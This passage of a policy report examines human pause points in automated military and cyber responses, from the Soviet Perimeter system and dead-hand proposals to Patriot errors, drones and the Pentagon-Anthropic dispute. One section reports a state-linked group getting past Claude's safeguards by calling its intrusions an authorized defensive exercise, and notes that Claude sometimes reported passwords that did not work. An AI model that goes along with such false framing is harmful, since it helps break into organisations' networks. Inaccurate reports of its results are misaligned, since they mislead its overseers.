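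States may be better placed than traders to pause on their own. A market needs somebody to keep buying, so the firms that paused separately in 2010 made the fall worse. But in a military conflict, if one side's AI agents hold back, the other side's agents have less to react to, and the fighting may slow down without an outside party to halt it. The side that holds back does take a risk, which a dealer who leaves the market for ten minutes mostly avoids.

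A government can also meet several of the conditions within its own forces. A defence ministry doesn't need a rival's consent to put its agents on one network and give one officer the power to disconnect them all. Knight Capital had that much control over its servers in 2012, but its staff spent 45 minutes looking for the fault because nobody had decided beforehand when to shut the servers down.

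## Why do states give up the chance to stop?

Knight Capital lacked an off-switch by mistake, but states have sometimes given up a pause point on purpose. They may have only seconds to respond to an attack, as when a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile. A government may also want its forces to retaliate even if an enemy has killed its leaders or cut their communications. Finally, a threat can be easier to believe if the person who made it can no longer back out.

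Governments that automate for speed or survival would usually keep the chance to pause if they could, but those seeking credibility give it up deliberately. As long as a leader can still stop the response, a rival may hope to persuade them to do so.

### The game of chicken

Strategists explain credibility with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The table gives invented payoffs, with Red's result first in each pair.

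| | Blue swerves | Blue drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Red swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Red drives on** | 1, −1 | −20, −20 |

Each driver does best by driving on while the other swerves, but a crash is far worse than losing. If Red announces that she will never swerve, Blue has little reason to believe her, because swerving would still be her best move if he drove on. But if she throws her steering wheel out of the window, she can't swerve. Blue then loses 1 by swerving or 20 by driving on, so he swerves.

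A government that makes a nuclear threat has the same difficulty as Red. If each state can destroy the other even after a first strike, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris" if the Soviet Union attacked France.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a threat could work without being certain to be carried out. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountaineers tied to the same rope. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump. But if one moves closer to the edge, a fatal slip becomes more likely for both, and the other may give in to get him to move back. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

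Even a small chance that Red will drive on can make swerving the better choice for Blue. If Blue thinks this chance is *q*, the payoffs in the table give him an average of −*q* for swerving and (1 − *q*) − 20*q* for driving on. Swerving is better once *q* is above 1 in 20. If the payoff from a crash were −1,000 for each driver instead of −20, swerving would be better once *q* was above 1 in 1,000.

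An automatic launch system could make a threat more believable in two ways. It takes the decision away from a leader who might lose his nerve, and it might malfunction, which adds to the risk the other side has to consider. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that computers "do not care" whether using nuclear weapons would be irrational, unless somebody programs them to. Governments can also commit themselves by making threats in public, putting missiles on high alert or giving launch authority to junior officers, but a person still has to decide to fire. People also have to build an automatic system and switch it on, and they may keep an override. The override would restore a pause point, but a rival who knew about it could hope somebody would use it.

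### What the rival has to know

A commitment can change a rival's behaviour only if he knows about it, believes it and has time to react. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away her steering wheel achieves nothing if the other driver doesn't see her do it, suspects she has a spare, or is already too close to turn.

An automatic response can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. Germany's plan to seize Liège in 1914 could not deter Russia from mobilizing because it was kept secret, even from the German chancellor. Slate quotes the best-known statement of this point, from the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if the country is attacked. The title character asks why the Soviets told nobody, since secrecy defeats the machine's purpose.

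Making a rival believe in an automated response is harder than making the rival aware of it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could demonstrate its system, announce it publicly so that backing down would be embarrassing, or tell its rival in private. It might also stay vague, because even an uncertain claim could worry the other side. A demonstration can show that a system works, but not that it is switched on at a given time or that nobody has kept an override.

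A threat of automatic response must reach the other side early enough to keep it from triggering the response by accident. If Russia announced an automatic response to NATO aircraft only after they had crossed the line that triggers it, the pilots would have no chance to turn back.

### The Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union built something close to the machine in the film, called Perimeter or the Dead Hand, and kept it secret. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich had the job of perfecting this "partially automatic" system, which went on combat duty in 1985. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains how it fitted into the ordinary procedure for ordering a launch.

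1. If the early-warning system reports an attack, a duty officer sets up a conference call among the country's leaders. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command".
2. The preliminary command connects the channels that carry launch orders, which are physically unable to carry them in peacetime. It also lets a reserve command post order a launch if certain conditions hold.
3. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
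4. The reserve post checks whether it can still reach the leaders and the central command post of the General Staff, the military high command. If it can, the decision stays with them.
5. If there have been explosions and nobody answers, officers at the reserve post assess the situation and may order a launch.
6. Special command missiles take off and broadcast the order directly to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

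*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test of the last step. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The first relayed a launch order from space to the second, which flew from its silo in Kazakhstan to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

Witnesses disagree about whether step five needed a person. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews with Soviet officers and weapons designers, conducted for the Pentagon. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed the trigger, said that it "was never realized" and that Marshal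 Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

Surikov's version is more likely. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that a fully automatic mode had too little support among the leadership, and he concludes that the system never operated that way. Blair's account, based on interviews with people who designed and ran the system, also includes a small team in the bunker, although it describes their work as "mechanical procedures". Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says there were three duty officers. Nobody outside Russia seems to know how free the officers were to refuse.

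Even with that freedom, the officers would have had a poor pause point. They would have known that bombs had exploded and that Moscow was silent, but perhaps not who had attacked or whether anyone was trying to arrange a ceasefire.

Perimeter may nevertheless have protected an earlier and more important pause. The journalist Nicholas Thompson argued in a radio interview (Raz, 2009) that its real purpose was to restrain the Soviet leadership. Leaders who think they have ten minutes before they die may launch on a false alarm. If they know that somebody can retaliate after their deaths, they can wait to find out whether the radar has picked up missiles or a flock of geese. Admiral Winnefeld's proposal for a delayed American order has the same aim.

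Podvig supports part of this argument. The preliminary command was not an order to fire, and Soviet procedure allowed leaders to wait for nuclear explosions before giving one. But Korobushin said the control systems he was responsible for were mainly meant to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. An order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Surikov said the best-informed Soviet leaders preferred to strike first because they doubted their forces could absorb an attack and still respond. Leaders with those doubts would have found Perimeter less reassuring than Thompson supposes.

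Raz asked why the Soviets had not announced Perimeter if it was supposed to deter anyone. Thompson answered that they were secretive even with their own arms negotiators, and that the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick the system if they had known about it. George Shultz, the US secretary of state when Perimeter went into service, was never told about it.

Podvig reports that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed using Perimeter as a public threat by switching on its automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the adversary. This would have visibly given up their control over whether to retaliate. The leadership never adopted the idea, so Perimeter helped preserve the ability to retaliate but did little to make the threat more credible. Western governments were openly sceptical of the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and they might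 not have believed an announcement about Perimeter either.

### Eisenhower's letters

The United States faced the same problem of survival and relied on predelegation. President Dwight Eisenhower signed letters that gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. His successor, John F. Kennedy, did not cancel the letters or issue new ones. General Thomas Power, who headed the Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, believed that he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with Kennedy.

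Blair compares this arrangement with Perimeter. American commanders could order retaliation if they had lost touch with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, much like the conditions that applied in the Soviet bunker. He says versions of the policy lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. The United States used less machinery than the Soviet Union but gave more people the authority to launch.

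Under predelegation a person still looks at the evidence. But a dead telephone line is weak evidence that a president is dead, and the strategic forces had many communications faults during the Cuban crisis. The requirement for explosions is therefore the more important safeguard. Predelegation also depends on the judgment and loyalty of each officer who holds the authority. Schwartz and Horowitz note that this danger can make a threat more believable, because a rival has to worry about a commander who cares less than the president does about the consequences.

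### Should the United States build its own?

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave an American president too little time to respond. They quote an engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch, whereas Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning. They therefore suggest that the president decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

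They considered three other solutions and saw drawbacks in each. The United States could put missiles on trucks and trains so that more would survive, but many Americans would die before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they call "antithetical to American values". Or it could place its own fast missiles near its rivals' borders, hoping that the shared danger would lead all sides to negotiate. They admitted that an AI system was also risky, in part because nobody can train one on repeated nuclear wars.

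Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the plan as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, restated it with more detail and safeguards. Soon after an election, the president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president which of these responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. The president would switch to automatic mode only in a crisis and would tell the adversary, which meets the first condition for a commitment. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on what the sensors showed, and a person would step in if they did not.

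The peacetime meeting is the best part of the proposal. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president responding to an attack would be doing it for the first time. But the meeting doesn't require automatic mode. A president could study the scenarios, record some preferences and still make the decision when an attack came. In automatic mode, a choice made soon after an election could control the response three years later to a crisis that nobody at the meeting had imagined.

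Requiring the algorithms to agree is also sensible, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. Programs trained on the same sensor records might all misread the same unusual event.

The fullest reply came from the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien, who disputes in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that warning time has shrunk much. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic vehicle that glides to its target after a rocket launch, is harder to track than an ordinary missile but slower over a long distance, so it gives a president more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but not a bomber base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington have been a real danger for decades, and the government has long prepared for them by spreading leaders among several sites.

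O'Brien's second objection is that a computer would lack reliable information in a crisis. Lowther and McGiffin mention a computer that became the world's best player of the board game Go, but Go players can always see where every piece is. In a crisis, an enemy feeds false data to the other side's sensors and, once fighting starts, attacks the satellites and communications that carry the true data. People would struggle to make sense of what was left, and O'Brien sees no sign that a computer would do better.

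He does want automation to help analysts. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the same Soviet cargo ship loading at a nuclear storage site and unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. A program that made such connections in time would give leaders more information to use during a pause.

O'Brien's evidence about Avangard dates from 2019 and doesn't address the worry about stealthy missiles that give no warning, but his alternatives do. He proposes mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, and submarines that carry a "letter of last resort", written orders for the captain to follow if the government has been destroyed. A captain with such a letter could spend days confirming that it had been. Automatic mode would retaliate sooner but would not stop the incoming warheads. Its only advantage is in using weapons that the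 attack would otherwise destroy, and submarines reduce the need for that.

### A threat from a computer, tested on British voters and politicians

The debate over an American dead hand is about deterring a nuclear attack, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a government could also use an automatic system offensively, to take territory and frighten others out of defending it. No state is known to have tried this, so they tested the idea in three survey experiments, reported in *Delegating Destruction*.

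Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real and, in the automated version, that the system is switched on.

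Study 1 took place in September 2023 with 800 British citizens, each of whom read one version. On average, those who read about the automated threat gave a 12.3 percentage point higher chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied Putin. The share who strongly opposed defying him rose from 10.9% to 20%. But between 42% and 47% still supported defying him, perhaps because they felt bound to help Estonia or thought he was bluffing.

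The automated version in Study 1 said outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. That wording might have exaggerated the effect, since a real system could have an override. For Study 2, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart in the other version, then surveyed about 1,060 people. Participants again found the automated threat more believable. They were also somewhat less willing to defy it, but this difference could have been due to chance.

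In October 2024, Study 3 tested the milder wording on 117 members of the British Parliament. Because the group was small, each member read both versions, in random order. Support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, but the members put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% either way.

| | Participants | Believed chance of nuclear use | Willingness to defy the threat | Fear of an accidental launch |
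|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 800 citizens | 12.3 points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| Study 2 | About 1,060 citizens | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| Study 3 | 117 members of Parliament | No difference | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

*The table gives the effect of the automated threat compared with the threat that Putin would carry out himself.*

The politicians' answers do not fit the theory well. It predicts that people back down because they think a machine is more likely to fire, but the members of Parliament became more cautious without thinking so. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The members may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, and so avoided the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that a frightening new machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters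 for backing down. Reading the two versions together may also have encouraged them to give different answers. The nine-point difference in a group of 117 is a net change of ten or eleven people, so it would be worth surveying politicians again before anyone relies on the result.

Schwartz and Horowitz also expected the automated threat to make the public see Russia as more dangerous and support more military spending. It did neither in Study 1, perhaps because any nuclear threat from Putin already pushed opinions close to their limit. If so, a government that automated its threat would face less political backlash than Schwartz and Horowitz predicted.

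The experiments show what some people say they would support when they are certain that the machine exists and is on. A real British cabinet would not have that certainty. Its intelligence agencies might know that Russia had built the software but not whether the latest order to activate it was genuine, and Putin would have strong reasons to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubts could weaken the threat, and they leave the size of the effect to later research. The experiments also leave out how the cabinet might respond, such as by trying to disable the system, asking China to put pressure on Moscow, or helping Estonia in a way that the sensors would not recognise. The answers also don't show whether a Russian leader would accept a machine that could start a nuclear war without his approval.

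### A false trigger, and two drivers without steering wheels

If a state can't stop an automated launch, it can't stop one triggered by mistake. Using the payoffs from the game of chicken, suppose Red's automatic threat makes Blue back down, but the machine has a chance *f* of firing anyway and causing the crash. Red's average result is (1 − *f*) − 20*f*, which is better than the result when both swerve only if *f* is below 1 in 21. If the payoff for a crash is −1,000 instead of −20, *f* has to be below 1 in 1,001. When the possible disaster is worse, a smaller risk is enough to frighten a rival, but a smaller chance of malfunction is also enough to make the threat not worth making.

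The risk of an accidental response depends heavily on the trigger. Perimeter responded to nuclear explosions, which are hard to confuse with anything else. The machine in the British surveys reacted to missile launches and strike aircraft, so a training flight or a false alarm could have set it off. When an interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might trigger the Dead Hand, he replied that it was off and that somebody would activate it only in a crisis. Leaving it off until then greatly reduces the number of days on which it could go wrong. But in a crisis more aircraft are flying and communications are under strain, and Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch clearly rose at such times.

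Automated responses can cause a disaster even when they work perfectly, if both governments commit themselves at once. In a game of chicken, the first driver to throw away her steering wheel wins, so each driver has a reason to do it early, before she knows what the other is doing. Suppose NATO programs its missiles to strike any Russian force that enters Estonia, while Russia programs a nuclear launch in response to any NATO missile. Each threat is meant to prevent a war, and might succeed if the other side learned of it in time. But if both governments switch their systems on during the same night, a Russian patrol that crosses the border by mistake could start a nuclear war before either government could announce its threat.

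## Which responses have already been handed to machines?

No public evidence shows that any government lets a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself, and even the Soviet Perimeter system seems to have had officers in its bunker. But since the 1980s warships have carried guns that can fire automatically, and companies let security software cut computers off their networks every day. The table shows the position at the end of 2026.

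| Domain | Trigger | What the machine may do alone | Who can stop it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship defence | A fast object on course for the ship | Fire, in automatic mode | The operator, within seconds |
| Patriot missile defence | A radar track that fits a stored description | Classify the track, and fire in automatic mode | The crew, in about a minute |
| Space-based interceptors (planned) | The heat of a rocket launch | Not settled | A duty officer, in well under two minutes |
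| Drones that lose their link | Loss of the radio signal | Finish the attack, and in a few models perhaps choose the target | Nobody |
| Cyber defence on one's own network | A suspicious pattern of activity | Isolate computers and lock accounts | Staff, mostly afterwards |
| Cyberattack by AI agents | A person's order | Most steps of a break-in | The people running it, at a few points |
| Nuclear early warning | Heat or radar signals | Detect and track missiles | Officers and the president, within minutes |

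### Guns and missiles

The Phalanx gun works only within roughly 1.5 km of the ship. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about five seconds, and one at twice the speed of sound in little more than two. The gun's computer therefore applies a simple test based on whether the object is approaching, how fast it is moving and whether it is on course to hit the ship.

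The short range and narrow test limit the damage from a mistake, because few friendly aircraft fly straight at a warship at high speed. American rules on such weapons are lenient. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons even requires no senior review for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they fire at equipment and not people.

The Patriot ground-based missile system applies a similar idea over tens of kilometres, where friendly aircraft are common. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path met the system's very broad criteria for one. The battery received no identification signal from the Tornado and had poor communications with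 other units. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry noted that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

After the first accident, the Army added a pause point by having crews keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April a Patriot unit saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, probably a false track caused by radar interference. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without ordering anyone to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White. The pause point failed because the officer did not realise that taking the launchers off standby was the last human decision.

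In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile system's operating procedures were largely automatic. The Army had designed them for heavy missile attacks, in which no crew could examine each radar track, but used them in Iraq, where there were few enemy missiles and thousands of allied flights.

### Interceptors in orbit

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. The interceptors, none of which is in service yet, would hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning and before it can release warheads and decoys.

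A solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes. If sensors need 60 seconds to detect a launch and work out the missile's course, and the nearest interceptor, 500 km away and averaging 5 km a second, needs 100 seconds to reach it, 20 seconds of that are left for a decision. A liquid-fuel missile that burns a minute longer would leave 80 seconds. Aides need 7 to 11 minutes just to find and brief a president, so permission to fire would have to come in advance, and a duty officer could at most hold a veto.

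A mistaken interception would do less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, since an interceptor destroys a rocket and not a city. But a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a missile in its first minutes of flight. A government whose satellite launcher was shot down over its own territory could well treat that as an attack, especially in a crisis.

### Drones that lose their link

A strike with a single drone in Ukraine usually takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Most drones also need an unbroken radio link, and they crash or drift away when jamming cuts it. Engineers have therefore built drones that switch from human to automatic control when they lose the signal.

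Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 drone could keep chasing a target the operator had already selected. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could also steer themselves and prioritise targets after losing contact, according to Just Security. According to a 2021 United Nations report, Turkish Kargu-2 drones may have attacked convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without any link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously.

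Russia's V2U drone seems to go furthest in handing attacks to a machine. Just Security reports that it can find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved, but the claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence. CSIS states that nobody has fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Neither account shows how often a V2U has attacked something that no person had chosen.

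Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radars by itself since the early 1990s. Working radars are relatively easy for a machine to identify because they give off a distinctive signal, whereas a drone that relies on a camera may have trouble telling an army truck from a civilian one.

Nobody can call a drone back after its link is lost, so the last pause point comes before then, and the situation can change afterwards. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The Pentagon's definitions do not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks. At 30 km an hour, each tank could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was seen, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The commander approved an attack on one formation and had no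 chance to check what else was in that area.

Just Security reads the Pentagon's directive to mean that American forces do not currently authorize offensive weapons that choose their own targets, and it knows of no report to the contrary. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Pentagon officials have repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The Pentagon is preparing for much wider use of drones. A new headquarters for the military's scattered drone programs is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

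### Cyber defence

An organisation can safely automate much of the defence of its own network. If a program suddenly encrypts hundreds of files, or an account logs in from two continents within an hour, security software can cut off the computer or lock the account at once, and staff review the case later. It makes sense to accept many false alarms, because an employee whose account is wrongly locked may lose a morning's work, while an unchecked attack could shut down a hospital.

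Undoing an action is harder when the same software runs on millions of machines. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to the security firm CrowdStrike's threat-detection software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand. This was an accident in peacetime, but during a crisis, a government whose computers all failed at once would probably suspect an enemy first.

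Japan's new law gives police and soldiers the power to reach into somebody else's network. No government has publicly acknowledged giving an AI agent standing authority to do the same. That is weak evidence that none has, since the public learned of MonsterMind only through Snowden.

### AI agents that break in

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed what it judged to be the first large cyberattack run mostly by AI. A state-linked group had got Claude to do the work by presenting it as an authorized defensive exercise. According to a 2026 commentary from the Modern War Institute at the US Army's West Point academy, Claude then looked for weaknesses, exploited them and collected passwords across roughly thirty organisations. By Anthropic's account, only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

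People intervened at only a few points, such as approving the move from scouting to breaking in. The attackers kept the pause points that mattered to them. The operation was not a pre-authorized response, because a person started it. But an agent with the same skills could carry out such a response if a government allowed an alarm to trigger it.

The commentary also describes a controlled 2026 evaluation in which an advanced model combined several weaknesses to get through simulated company networks. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) then warned that within months such models would "fundamentally reshape cyber operations". The evaluation is evidence of what a model can do when it is allowed to act, and the 2025 attack shows that at least one state-linked group has given a model that permission. Neither establishes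 whether a defence ministry has connected such a model to an alarm.

Speed is the main obstacle to supervising such an agent. The commentary's hypothetical agent makes hundreds of small decisions a minute. At 300 a minute, it would make another 100 while an officer spent 20 seconds reading an alert. The commentary argues that an action completed before anyone can intervene was in practice "taken without authority". That goes too far, because a standing order does give authority, even if there may be no time to withdraw it.

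A second warning in the commentary is more convincing. The attackers in 2025 got past the model's safeguards by lying to it about the purpose of the work. A rival could try to trick a defending agent in the same way into attacking the wrong country, which is the danger Snowden saw in MonsterMind.

### Nuclear warning and planning

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track missiles, but that people still judge whether a signal is a real threat. In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections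 that analysts might miss.

Fewer false tracks would help. Combining satellite and radar data is riskier, because it could remove the separate check that exposed the false alarm of June 1980. If one program interprets both sets of data before an officer sees either, a single error could look like matching readings from two sensors.

Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. The department is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it is also bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz said the United States "wants nothing to do with" AI in the deepest parts of nuclear command. He expects some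 AI to enter anyway, because nuclear and conventional forces share sensors. He answered the objection that nobody can train a warning program on real nuclear attacks by saying that human operators also train on simulations, so the useful comparison is between the program's performance and theirs.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives several reasons why governments are unlikely to let a machine decide to launch. An enemy could feed it false data. Elected leaders would face a public outcry, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share such power. Militaries also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, because most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This evidence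 is weaker than it looks, because the study covered only published requests and a military would probably keep such a project secret.

The political argument is weaker for leaders who fear dying in the first strike, which is the fear that led to Perimeter. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Outsiders do not know whether a machine would launch that strike, whether officers with predelegated authority would, or whether the law is a bluff. Horowitz worries more about countries like North Korea than about the United States, because countries whose nuclear forces might not survive a fast conventional attack have reason to adopt predelegation and launch on warning.

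### Advice in the war against Iran

American forces used AI in the 2026 war against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. This was decision support, in which a program recommends an action and a person must still order it. The US military's main software for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a program of record in March 2026, according to CSIS.

Decision support keeps a pause point before each strike, but a large number of strikes can weaken it. AI Frontiers reports that American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, an average of one every four minutes. The military had to check targets at that rate, but many teams worked at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one.

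Agahi warns against relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them. Her example is a strike that hit a primary school in Minab on 28 February. At least 123 children were among the more than 150 dead. A person who approves a target based on faulty information has the authority to stop the strike but no reason to do so, as happened on the USS Vincennes in 1988.

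People initiate actions under current American targeting rules, but the Pentagon's revised doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control, according to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was summarising a Western press report, so the doctrine's exact wording remains uncertain.

### What American rules require

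American policy does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Another Congressional Research Service note (2026) adds that the requirement for human judgment does not mean there is a human in the loop.

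The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. Its 90-day deadline for the first update passed in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, which leaves the 2023 text in force. The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action "as needed", but it doesn't specify how quickly.

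CSIS wants the new version to cover software as well as drones and missiles. CSIS argues that if a program chooses the targets and assigns a drone to each, the program is the weapon that needs reviewing.

Congress is considering stricter rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 would require that operators be able to supervise these systems, receive adequate monitoring data, and intervene or take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These requirements meet three of the four conditions for a pause point, but the association's summary mentions no minimum time for the operator to act. The draft would also create a record of failures and near misses, which could reveal a problem like Patriot's before it killed anyone. However, it also urges the Pentagon to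 "maximize uses" of the technology, and Congress could still change any of these provisions.

The main provision in force on nuclear weapons is section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. It states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate draft goes further and would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still allow AI to help select nuclear targets, a use that a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

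### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Arms Control Association reports. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

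The disagreement mattered in practice because "any lawful use" could include weapons that choose their own targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. The government refused any restrictions and argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The White House memorandum of June requires that no company be able to disable a model that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

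The government has a point about off-switches. A company's staff would lack the secret intelligence and the public authority to judge whether to stop a military operation, so their switch would make a poor pause point. But a contract that keeps a model out of certain weapons takes effect before a crisis begins and doesn't require the company to judge the crisis.

On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation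 Upheld* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

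## How could AI agents with standing orders turn an incident into a crisis?

In the invented case of the wiped server, only one side had an AI agent. Suppose the rival's air force has one too, with an order to disable any network that attacks its radar. The ministry's agent wipes the server. The rival's agent traces the attack and knocks out part of the ministry's logistics system, and the ministry's agent now has a second attack to respond to. Both agents are doing what their governments approved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that automated systems and people with incomplete information can together cause escalation without any AI deciding to start a conflict.

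Nobody has publicly reported two governments' AI agents exchanging attacks like this, so the concern is based on reasoning and on accidents in other fields. Pause points could disappear in five ways, several of which could happen on the same night.

### One approval covers many later acts

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and most observers believe the United States and Israel built it. It had to work inside networks with no internet connection, where its operators could not direct it. Weapons analyst Paul Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it therefore relied on sophisticated automation. Whoever approved its release also approved everything it would do in those networks, without knowing when it would act or on which machines.

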